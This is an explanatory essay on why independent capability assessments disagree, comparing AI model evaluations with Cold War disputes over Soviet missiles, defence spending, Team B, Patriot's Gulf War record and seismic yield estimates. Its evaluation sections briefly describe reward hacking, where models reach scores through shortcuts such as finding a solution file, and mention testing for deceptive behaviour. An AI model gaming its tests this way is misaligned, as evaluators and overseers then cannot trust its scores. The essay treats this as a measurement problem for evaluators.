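# Comparing independent assessments of military and AI capability: common measures, reporting templates and data sharing

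## What makes two capability assessments comparable

A capability assessment is a judgement about what a system, such as a missile, an armoured division or an AI model, can do. It draws on tests, documents, interviews and any other evidence the assessor can get. Defence ministries use these judgements to decide how large their forces should be, and AI developers use them to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Several assessments of one system should be more informative together than any one of them alone, but assessors have often measured different things under different conditions and reported too little for anyone else to see the differences.

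Most assessments of the leading ("frontier") AI models come from the companies that build them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their models before release and publish the results in a system card. Governments have set up institutes for similar work, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Independent organisations also test frontier models. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models work on their own, SecureBio concentrates on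 biology, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour. An audit is an assessment in which an outside party checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. An evaluation is a single test within an assessment.

Suppose two assessors each give the same AI model 100 exercises in breaking into computer networks. Assessor A reports a success rate of 66% and calls the model capable. Assessor B reports 30% and calls it not capable. With 100 exercises, the standard error of each figure is below five percentage points, so luck in the choice of exercises is unlikely to explain the 36-point gap. Both figures may be correct answers to different questions, so a reader cannot safely assume that one assessor made a mistake or that the true rate is the average, 48%. The reader can find out only if both assessors disclose how they got from their observations to their conclusions.

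### From observation to verdict

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation down into elements such as the capability, the task, the system under test, its inputs, the criteria for a good output and the metric. Adding the evidence available to the assessor and the threshold for the verdict gives eight steps at which A and B may differ. The table continues the invented example, with one possible difference at each step.

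| Step | Assessor A (66%, "capable") | Assessor B (30%, "not capable") |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Helping a trained person to break in | Breaking in without help |
| Exact system | The model with its refusals switched off | The public version, which declines some exercises |
| Tasks | Exercises built on well-known software flaws | Exercises built on unpublished flaws |
| Test conditions | Ten hours per exercise, with tools and a memory for notes | One hour, with a command line only |
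| Scoring rule | Solved if any of three attempts succeeds | Average over all attempts |
| Scale | Share of exercises solved | Share weighted by the time a skilled human needs |
| Evidence seen | Final scores only | Full transcripts, from which B struck out runs where the model had found a solution file |
| Threshold | 50% | 80% |

Any of the first seven differences could account for the gap by itself. The last leaves the figures alone and changes the verdict.

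**Construct.** The construct is the capability that the assessor wants to measure, as distinct from the test score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines it as a theoretical attribute that nobody can observe directly. Both constructs in the table could be called "cyber capability", so the label alone does not identify the construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define the construct before testing, state what they leave out and measure its components separately. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that more than half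 relied on a contested definition or had none.

**Exact system.** Assessors need to report more than a model's name to identify what they tested. Carro and colleagues ask for the model's version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, and its operating context, including the access method, settings, tools and computing budget. The company that hosts the model also matters. Hosts may limit how much text the model can take in, or store its internal numbers at lower precision to save money, and the International Network warns that the same underlying model can then have materially different capabilities. Safeguards are another common difference. Most scoring schemes count a refusal as a failure, although it may be no evidence of what the model could do.

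The tasks in an assessment are a sample of everything that the capability being assessed covers, and assessors can choose different samples. If the questions were already in the model's training data, its score will be higher than it would be on unseen questions. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but an assessor without them cannot rerun the test. Scale AI, a data company, kept the 600 chemistry questions in DualChem private, having developed them in partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

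**Test conditions.** A model needs a harness to carry out a task, as opposed to answering a question. The harness, which many evaluators call a scaffold, is the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the model. Assessors differ in the harness they use and in elicitation, which is the effort they make to get the model's best performance, for instance by rewording instructions or allowing more reasoning before an answer.

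According to the International Network, evaluators should always score outputs in the same way for every model, but how far they should standardise the way models produce those outputs depends on the purpose of the assessment. A model's results with a prompt that suits it badly are weak evidence of what it can do. However, an evaluator who adjusts prompts on the questions used for the final score is fitting the method to the test, which the Network calls "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". It suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results only on the rest.

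**Scoring rule.** Suppose the model has a 30% chance of success at each attempt on every exercise, independently of its other attempts. Averaged over attempts, its expected score is 30%. If A allows three attempts and counts an exercise as solved when at least one succeeds, a rule known as pass@3, the expected score is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 1 − 0.343 ≈ 66%.

A and B disagree only because they use different scoring rules. The model's behaviour is the same in both. A reader cannot convert one figure into the other without further data. A model that always solves 30 of the exercises and never solves the other 70 scores 30% under both rules, and only the results of individual attempts can distinguish it from the model that A and B assessed.

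**Scale.** A percentage score is meaningful only relative to a set of tasks. NIST's report AI 800-3 therefore estimates "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across the wider pool of questions that a benchmark represents, and quantifies the uncertainty. METR often reports a time horizon instead, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. A two-hour horizon and a 66% score could describe the same runs. To link the two scales, both assessors must have measured some of the same tasks or models.

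**Evidence seen.** Access terms set out what an assessor may see, test, keep and publish, and for how long. SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, whereas AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, states that 20 or more are often necessary. Models sometimes score well through a shortcut in the task or the scorer instead of doing the intended work, which evaluators call reward hacking. An assessor needs the transcripts to identify and exclude these runs, so one who receives only the scores makes no mistake by including them.

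**Threshold.** The line between "capable" and "not capable" depends on the decision at stake. An attacker who can easily try again may need only one success in ten attempts, while a firm that wants to hand its security testing over to a model would want near certainty. Even if A and B had both measured 66%, thresholds of 50% and 80% would have produced opposite verdicts. This disagreement is perhaps the easiest to resolve, if both assessments include the score with the verdict.

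### Reliability, reproducibility and validity

An assessment is reliable if the same assessor gets the same result on repeating it, reproducible if another assessor also gets that result, and valid if the result reflects what the assessment is meant to measure. Writers on AI testing do not always distinguish reliability from reproducibility, but the difference is important for outside audits because an assessor with a private harness and undocumented prompts may for years get consistent results that nobody else can reproduce.

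Even in the simplest case, an evaluation cannot be repeated exactly. A model's outputs vary even when evaluators set its "temperature", which governs the randomness in its choice of words, to zero, for reasons such as how the host groups requests. The International Network therefore recommends running several trials per question and stating the uncertainty. For reproducibility, it asks evaluators to record the model version, host, code, prompts and settings, and to keep full logs. When CAISI put draft guidance out for comment in January 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge" (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

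Validity is harder to establish, since no one can compare the score directly with the capability itself. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the indirect evidence that measurement specialists accept. The test should cover the full scope of the construct, not just the part that is easy to score. Its results should agree with some outside criterion and correlate with results on related tests but not with results on unrelated ones.

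Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the last of these checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings matched for each pair of benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and other capabilities matched about as closely across labels as within them. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, matched more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept.

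One of their cases shows how assessments can agree and still be wrong. BBQ is a question-answering test of social bias, and developers often report its accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model. But that score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. Two assessors could both run BBQ carefully and get the same score, yet both might be measuring reasoning. Agreement between assessors is good evidence of validity only to the extent that their methods differ, because methods that share a flaw will produce the same error.

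Disagreement between tests needs the same caution. Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation between two tests may mean that one is invalid, or that their makers understood the concept in different but defensible ways. Desai and colleagues also used broad groupings and left out tasks with more than one exchange, so their findings do not carry over directly to tests in which a model works for hours with tools.

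### A score as an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that the step from score to capability is always an inference. It rests on a theory of what being capable means, and evaluators mostly leave that theory unstated. The one that Jo and Wilson find behind nearly all current evaluations is classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

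φ = θ + ε.

The error averages zero and does not depend on θ. Capability is then simply average performance, and every question counts equally.

Item response theory, which underlies much adaptive testing of students, starts from an unobserved ability instead. With a single ability θ, the probability of a correct answer to question *i* is

Pr(correct) = σ(*a*ᵢθ − *b*ᵢ),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty and *a*ᵢ expresses how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Two models with equal accuracy can now receive different ability estimates, if their errors fall on questions with different values of *a*ᵢ. Other theories describe capability as a set of skills. Jo and Wilson fitted two of these to the same answers and got noticeably different scores for social reasoning: one theory could explain poor film recommendations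 only by a lack of social reasoning, while the other could also put them down to a lack of world knowledge.

All these theories come from the study of people, and they treat deviations from ability as random noise. For AI models Jo and Wilson consider this assumption false. They write the score on question *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + εᵢ,

where *s* is the effect of the question's wording, *r* that of settings such as temperature and *g* that of context, including any standing instructions to the model. An assessor who repeats a test under one fixed set of conditions averages out ε but not the other terms. Two assessors can therefore each be highly reliable and go on disagreeing however many trials they run.

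To measure the effect of wording, Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight tasks, with 20 variants of each question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from average accuracy over the variants by up to 15 percentage points, and whether it was higher or lower depended on the model and the task. On a task about judging causes, some pairs of models swapped ranks. Accuracy changed less for two larger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, by roughly 0 to 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. None of these models is near the current frontier, so the size of the effect in frontier models is still unknown. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the seven models in the same order. The choice between the two theories seems to affect the ranking less than the size of the gaps between models and what those gaps mean.

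Jo and Wilson consider two objections. Some developers regard benchmarks as engineering tools, for which a quick average is good enough if it helps them improve the next version. Others care whether a score predicts events in real use, such as failures or accidents, not whether it corresponds to some inner skill. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but reply that the assumptions are present either way and cause trouble once someone quotes the score outside its original setting. This reply is persuasive for audits, because regulators and customers are bound to reuse the figures. It is less persuasive for a developer comparing two drafts of one model under constant conditions.

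They propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators explain what a higher score means, what structure they assume in the tasks, which sources of variation they hold fixed or average over, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. Completed cards from A and B would probably show why their results disagree. The cards would not provide a way to convert 30% into 66%, since scores from different theories represent different constructs. Averaging over rewordings does not fully solve the problem either. It recovers the true score only if the effects of wording cancel out across all the natural ways of putting a question. Nobody can observe all of these, so two assessors who generate their variants differently may still arrive at different averages.

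## Military assessments that disagreed about the same forces and weapons

Defence analysts disagreed about military capability long before anyone tested an AI model, and the US government has since declassified many of their papers. The available documents show what each side measured and what evidence it had in four disputes, over Soviet missiles, the Soviet defence budget, Soviet war aims and an American air-defence weapon. Only the dispute over missile numbers ended with a count that both sides could check their figures against.

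### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. For the next four years, US agencies forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. They issued these joint forecasts, called National Intelligence Estimates, under the Director of Central Intelligence, and an agency that disagreed could put its own figure in a footnote.

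Howard Stoertz, interviewed for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, recalled that the agencies largely agreed while they were estimating the earliest date by which the Soviet Union might have some arbitrary number of missiles, such as 100 or 500. Around the end of 1959, they began to forecast the force that Soviet leaders would actually build. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), reports that Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied to suspicious senators that better evidence had also changed the forecast. But the agencies were now estimating something different, and nobody could estimate it without an assumption about Soviet aims.

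All the agencies forecast the number of missiles on launchers, a unit later used in the counting rules of arms-control treaties. They based their forecasts on the force they thought Soviet planners would want. In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), the majority calculated that 400–500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably let the Soviet Union severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The majority saw no sign of the crash programme this would have required. They assumed the Soviet Union wanted a more modest force for deterrence and pre-emptive attack, and forecast 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 and 350–450 in mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief assumed that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and also rated the missile as more accurate and reliable than the majority did. He forecast 185 launchers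 in mid-1961 and 640 in mid-1963.

The two sides' estimates for mid-1961 were therefore almost the same, and both were far too high. Later analysis of the Soviet programme, which Parkinson and Potter reproduce, put the actual number of launchers at 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The agencies had all seen continued tests of the first Soviet ICBM and inferred that the Soviet Union would deploy it in large numbers, not knowing that Soviet leaders had decided to build very few.

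In August 1960 the agencies re-examined the evidence. In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. They drew up three illustrative programmes that would give 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy backed 200, the Director of Central Intelligence 400 and the Air Force 700. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, since analysts had looked for missile sites and not found them, and that dismissing it as insufficient would lead to overestimates.

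This argument about missing evidence continued into the following summer. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), dated June, gives two possible reasons why the agencies had confirmed no sites in the field. Either their coverage was too thin and Soviet secrecy too good, or there was little to find, and the agencies could not tell which. Air Force intelligence favored the first explanation and estimated at least 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy estimated no more than a few. The table shows the estimates for mid-1961 made as that date approached. Its August 1960 figures come from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

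| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | A few |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) | About 50 | No separate figure |
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agencies also tried to settle the matter jointly. According to a recollection published by the Department of Defense, a group of analysts from several agencies reported in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. The agencies then formed a permanent working group, with an Air Force chairman, to examine every location that Air Force intelligence suspected. The procedure was sensible, but it could achieve little until there were pictures of the locations.

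Corona reconnaissance satellites had been returning film since August 1960. By September 1961 their pictures gave the agencies good coverage of more than half the areas where Soviet missile deployment was most likely, according to CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The agencies had positively identified three complexes, all still under construction, and cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. The declassified text omits the sources, but Parkinson and Potter credit agents and intercepted communications as well as photographs.

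Common data narrowed the dispute but did not end it. The Air Force lowered its estimate from at least 120 launchers to about 50 and gave four reasons for going no lower, one of which is still secret. The other three were that tests of the first missile continued, that the Soviets could have adapted the new launch pads for it, and that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force. The last reason was an assumption about motives, which photographs of launch sites could not correct. For mid-1963, the Air Force forecast about 250 launchers and the majority forecast 75–125, a range that included the eventual total of 91.

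### Soviet defence spending in dollars and roubles

The Soviet Union did not publish a believable defence budget, so the CIA built one from the bottom up. Its analysts estimated how many soldiers, tanks, ships and other items the Soviet armed forces used and then multiplied each quantity by a price. They did this with two sets of prices:

dollar cost = Σ *p*ᵢ(US) × *q*ᵢ

rouble cost = Σ *p*ᵢ(Soviet) × *q*ᵢ

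Here *q*ᵢ is the quantity of item *i* and *p*ᵢ its price in the country named. The dollar cost is what the United States would have had to pay for the Soviet effort, so it is useful for comparing the size of the two countries' efforts. The rouble cost, divided by gross national product (GNP), gives the burden on the Soviet economy. The CIA put the dollar cost of Soviet programmes in 1983 at $235 billion, 15% more than US outlays of $204 billion, but that gap does not measure a difference in burden.

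The choice of prices can also change whether one country appears to have the larger force. Suppose the Soviet Union has 400 soldiers and 4 missiles, and the United States has 200 soldiers and 6 missiles. At US prices of $10,000 a soldier and $1 million a missile, each force costs $8 million. At Soviet prices of 2,000 roubles a soldier and 1 million roubles a missile, the Soviet force costs 4.8 million roubles and the American one 6.4 million. The Soviet force is a quarter smaller in roubles but equal in dollars because dollar prices give more weight to soldiers, and the Soviet Union has more of them.

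The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* notes that defence appeared to take about the same share of GNP in the Soviet Union and the United States, even though Soviet GNP was about half that of the United States and Soviet military programmes were at least as large. Part of the explanation is that the size of the programmes and the share of GNP were measured in different prices. The CIA's rouble prices for weapons may also have been too low, which would have made the Soviet share look smaller than it was.

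In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles, and with it the estimated share of national output. The increase came from higher estimates of Soviet prices. The estimated physical forces, which are the quantities in the formulas above, hardly changed, so the dollar cost was largely unaffected. CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) gives the new totals as 40–45 billion roubles in 1970 and 52–57 billion in 1976, at constant 1970 prices. CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, which covers 1967–77, gives the share of GNP as 11–12% if "defence" is defined as in US accounts, or 12–13% on a broader definition closer to Soviet practice.

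The CIA's higher spending estimate reflected a correction to prices, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the Soviet Union had doubled its forces. Senator William Proxmire had asked Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency until 1975, whether the military's share of GNP had changed or only the estimate. Graham said that the estimates had been wrong and that the Soviet Union had consistently spent 15%. If the CIA's price correction was right, the revision was in one respect reassuring, because the Soviet defence industry was much less efficient than the agency had supposed, with the same tanks costing the economy twice as much.

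*The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a press article, disputed that prices were the whole explanation. The revision had also doubled procurement's share of military spending, returning it to its 1960 level of 40%. With both the total and procurement's share doubled, estimated procurement spending rose fourfold. The article inferred that the CIA must also have raised its estimate of how many weapons the Soviet Union was buying, or how good they were. A fourfold error in price would be large, but the totals alone cannot rule it out, because each is a price multiplied by a quantity. The critics would have needed the CIA's item-by-item lists to separate the two.

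By 1986 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had come to agree that the military's share of Soviet GNP had risen from 12–14% in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. They also moved the start of the slowdown in spending growth from 1976 to 1974. Neither agency had true Soviet accounts to check its estimates against.

### Team A and Team B, 1976

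The missile gap had narrowed when analysts received better data, which gave reason to hope that people with the same data would agree. In 1976 the US government came close to testing this. George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, commissioned outside experts (Team B) to review the intelligence on Soviet strategic forces that the government's own estimators (Team A) were using that year. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a draft memorandum from February 1977, describes the purpose as an independent look at the data available for the estimate.

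The panel that caused the controversy dealt with Soviet strategic objectives. Its report, published in declassified form as CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), attacked the official estimators' methods as much as it offered an alternative forecast. Team B accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as American ones did. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints extracts with a favourable introduction, Team B also complained that the estimators had neglected Soviet culture and politics, given way to political pressure and rivalry between agencies, and looked at each weapons programme in isolation.

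The two teams disagreed about Soviet objectives, for which neither had a metric. Analysts can count launchers, but they have to infer objectives, and the same missile programme is consistent with several. An analyst who believes that both superpowers regard nuclear war as unwinnable will see a build-up as insurance or a search for parity, while one who believes that Soviet doctrine aims at victory will see it as preparation for a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Team B's report featured the second reading prominently.

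A calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart this can leave two careful analysts. Suppose the observed build-up is twice as likely if Moscow seeks a first-strike capability as if it does not. Under Bayes' rule, each analyst doubles their starting odds. One who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 2 to 9, which is 18%. One who began at 90%, or 9 to 1, moves to 18 to 1, which is 95%. Both have read the evidence correctly and become more worried, but they still disagree widely. To bring them together, they would need evidence that is far more probable under one hypothesis than the other, which more photographs of missiles would not have provided.

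The exercise was a poor experiment in some respects, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to assumptions held in good faith. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed it in its February 1978 report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. The Committee accepted that outside review was legitimate and found some of Team B's criticisms valid, especially on technical intelligence. But it found that the organisers had drawn the panel on objectives from only one segment of opinion. That panel had spent much of its effort criticising much older estimates, although the agreed task was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 one. As a result, readers could not compare the two documents' answers to the same questions.

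One-sided accounts leaked to the press, which reported that pressure from Team B had shaped the official estimate. The covering letter to that estimate, released by the CIA, denies this. If Team B had influenced Team A, their later agreement on any point would have been weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

The argument over Team B is still not settled. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* concludes that the outcome of a Soviet first strike would have been highly uncertain and that even a theoretical capability probably could not have produced political gains. The National Institute for Public Policy maintains that Team B improved the CIA's analysis and that some of the errors the team identified persist. These claims are compatible, because Team B could have been right that the official estimators assumed too much about Soviet thinking but wrong about what Soviet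 leaders could achieve.

### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and the US Army used its Patriot air-defence missile against them. On 15 February 1991, President Bush announced at the Patriot factory that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged. By April 1992, the Army estimated that the 158 Patriots fired had destroyed only about 70% of their Scud targets in Saudi Arabia and about 40% in Israel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992).

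"Intercepted" and "destroyed" mean different things. A Patriot can explode close to a Scud without damaging it, break up its body without harming the warhead, or knock it off course. Pushing the Scud a few kilometres to one side may be enough for a commander protecting an airfield, but people on the ground usually care most about whether the warhead still explodes near them.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, examined the evidence behind the Army's figures. On 7 April, in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), it told a House subcommittee that two principal documents did not support the project manager's claim of success against 70% of Scuds. In September, the GAO's second *Operation Desert Storm* report (1992) graded the evidence. It found strong evidence in about 9% of cases that the Patriot had destroyed its target, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot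 fragments embedded in it. In another 16% the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close. The Army had not collected the performance data needed for a firm answer.

The 9% is the share of cases with strong evidence of success. Patriots may have destroyed other Scuds without leaving such evidence, so the figure does not confirm the critics' belief that Patriot almost always failed. A published abstract of the report uses different denominators for the two percentages, applying the 9% to Patriot "launches" and the 16% to "engagements". These counts could differ substantially because crews often fired more than one Patriot at a Scud.

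Two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied film shot by television crews, which the Army had ignored. Theodore Postol presented this work at the same April hearing in a statement entitled *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992). *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) gives a fuller account. Lewis and Postol counted a success only if the Patriot destroyed the warhead. The videos showed many misses and a few hits that left the warhead intact, and they found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

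| Assessor | What counted as success | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Bush, February 1991 | Scud "intercepted" | Not stated | 41 of 42 |
| Army, April 1992 | Scud destroyed or disabled | Army records | About 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |
| GAO, September 1992 | Target destroyed, with strong evidence | Fragments in recovered Scuds and similar traces | About 9%, and weaker evidence in another 16% |
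| Lewis and Postol, 1993 | Warhead destroyed | Television film | No unambiguous case |

Patriot's defenders criticised both the scientists' criteria and their evidence. *Response to Science & Global Security Article* argued that the definition of success "virtually guarantee[d]" a finding of complete failure. This objection has merit if the film could seldom show a success even when one occurred. News cameras of the time recorded about 30 frames a second. If a Patriot and a Scud approach each other at three kilometres a second, they close about 100 metres between frames, so the film may not show their closest approach. A later frame may still show the Scud continuing intact to the ground, which is much better evidence of a miss than the absence of a visible hit. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) examined whether about 140 such videos could conclusively prove that Patriot had hit nothing,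 which is harder to prove than that it usually missed.

The Army's evidence had its own weakness, because many apparent interceptions may have been badly welded Scuds breaking up in flight, as critics told the Los Angeles Times (1992). A warhead that failed to explode is therefore poor evidence of a Patriot success unless one knows how often Scuds failed when no Patriot was near them. If 30% of unengaged Scuds were duds, a 30% dud rate among engaged Scuds would not show that Patriot had any effect. The Army stood by the weapon, calling it "a terrific success story, tactically, psychologically and politically". Patriot could have succeeded psychologically and politically without destroying a single warhead, but the Army's percentages were meant to measure a different kind of success.

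*Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed two official Army studies and the video analysis and found "an absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and the film. At least one of the two must be wrong about some engagements, but the contradiction does not establish Patriot's success rate. Nobody can now record the data that the Army did not collect in 1991. The manufacturer has upgraded Patriot since the war, so its later performance cannot show how well the 1991 version worked.

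### Different data, different metrics and different assumptions

The missile gap dispute was mainly about data, although the agencies disagreed less because they held different evidence than because they all had too little. All of them counted launchers, and once photographs showed where the launchers were, the majority and the Air Force both cut their estimates towards the low figure that the Army and Navy had already reached. The Patriot dispute was also about data, since the Army and its critics relied on largely separate records.

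Some assessments disagreed because they used different metrics. Dollar costings of Soviet defence measured its size and rouble costings measured its burden on the economy, so they could differ and both be right. The 1976 revision corrected only one of the two. In the Patriot dispute, counting missiles as "intercepted", "destroyed" or "warhead destroyed" would have given different rates even with perfect recordings of every engagement.

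Team A and Team B are the clearest case of assessments that disagreed because their assumptions differed, though the choice of panel members and the teams' failure to answer the same questions widened the gap. Differing assumptions also caused the Air Force's last dissent over missiles, which was a smaller disagreement.

The remedies differ accordingly, and some must be in place before the assessment. The CIA could reprice the whole Soviet defence effort in 1976 because it had kept its estimates of quantities separate from its prices. Similarly, an AI assessor who keeps full transcripts can apply a new scoring rule years later. The Army could not have rescored Patriot's performance this way, even if everyone had accepted Lewis and Postol's definition of success in 1992, because it had no instrument records of most engagements.

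## How arms control made measurements comparable

Unlike the Army after the Gulf War, the United States had plenty of instrument records in its dispute with Moscow over Soviet nuclear tests, but it had difficulty converting them into the quantity that a treaty limited. The two governments made progress by measuring the same explosions together. Treaties on missiles and bombers used agreed counting rules, and the United Nations (UN) uses a standard form for reporting military spending.

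### From ground movement to kilotons

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty until 1990, but both said they were complying with it.

Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and both sides by convention define a kiloton as 10¹² calories. This left a small ambiguity, because only energy released promptly counts and "prompt" had no generally accepted definition, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress.

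The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so it estimated yields from seismic waves that reached stations thousands of kilometres away. The usual choice was the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth and arrives first. Each station's magnitude is

m = log(A/T) + C,

where A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and C is a correction for distance. The logarithm is to base ten, so one extra unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground movement at the same T. Analysts then average the magnitudes from many stations.

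Magnitude describes shaking at the surface. To get from there to the yield Y, in kilotons, seismologists use a second relation:

m = a + b log Y.

Here a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion and b is the rise in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Analysts estimate both constants from explosions of known yield. The United States mainly used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

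The constants depend on the rock. Nevada is geologically young, and the upper mantle beneath it is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy in a P wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. An explosion of the same yield therefore has a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a relation for each site, taken from earlier work:

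Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose that stations record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1. The Nevada relation gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, or a yield of about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk relation, applied to the same seismograms, gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.20, or about 160 kilotons.

Even for the correct site, the answer depends on which constants one uses. A National Academies report gives slightly different ones, and the table compares the two pairs.

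| Relation | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test | Yield at magnitude 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, Khalturin and colleagues | 5.68 | 491 kt |
| Nevada, National Academies | 5.74 | 392 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, Khalturin and colleagues | 6.08 | 158 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, National Academies | 6.13 | 139 kt |

The National Academies' constants are for yields below 150 kilotons, so the figure of 392 is an extrapolation. The last two rows matter more for a treaty. They differ by less than 0.05 of a magnitude unit at the limit, but one gives a yield above 150 kilotons and the other a yield below it. Using the constants for the right site removes the large error, but the estimate for a test close to the limit can still fall on either side of it.

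### The charge of Soviet cheating

US officials had early evidence that the Nevada constants did not work everywhere. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons, as van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993). American analysts could allow for the difference by subtracting a "bias correction" from the magnitudes of Soviet tests, but they had to decide how large it should be.

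When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration privately protested to Moscow. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a bias correction was necessary. It recommended a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be relatively sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

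The relations above give a rough idea of the error this caution caused. At 150 kilotons, magnitudes at the two sites differ by 0.40. An analyst who subtracts only 0.20 from a Soviet magnitude of 6.08 and then uses the Nevada relation will get about 265 kilotons for a test exactly at the limit. The government's own constants were classified, so its actual error may have differed, but correcting for only half the difference would have made lawful tests near the limit look like clear violations.

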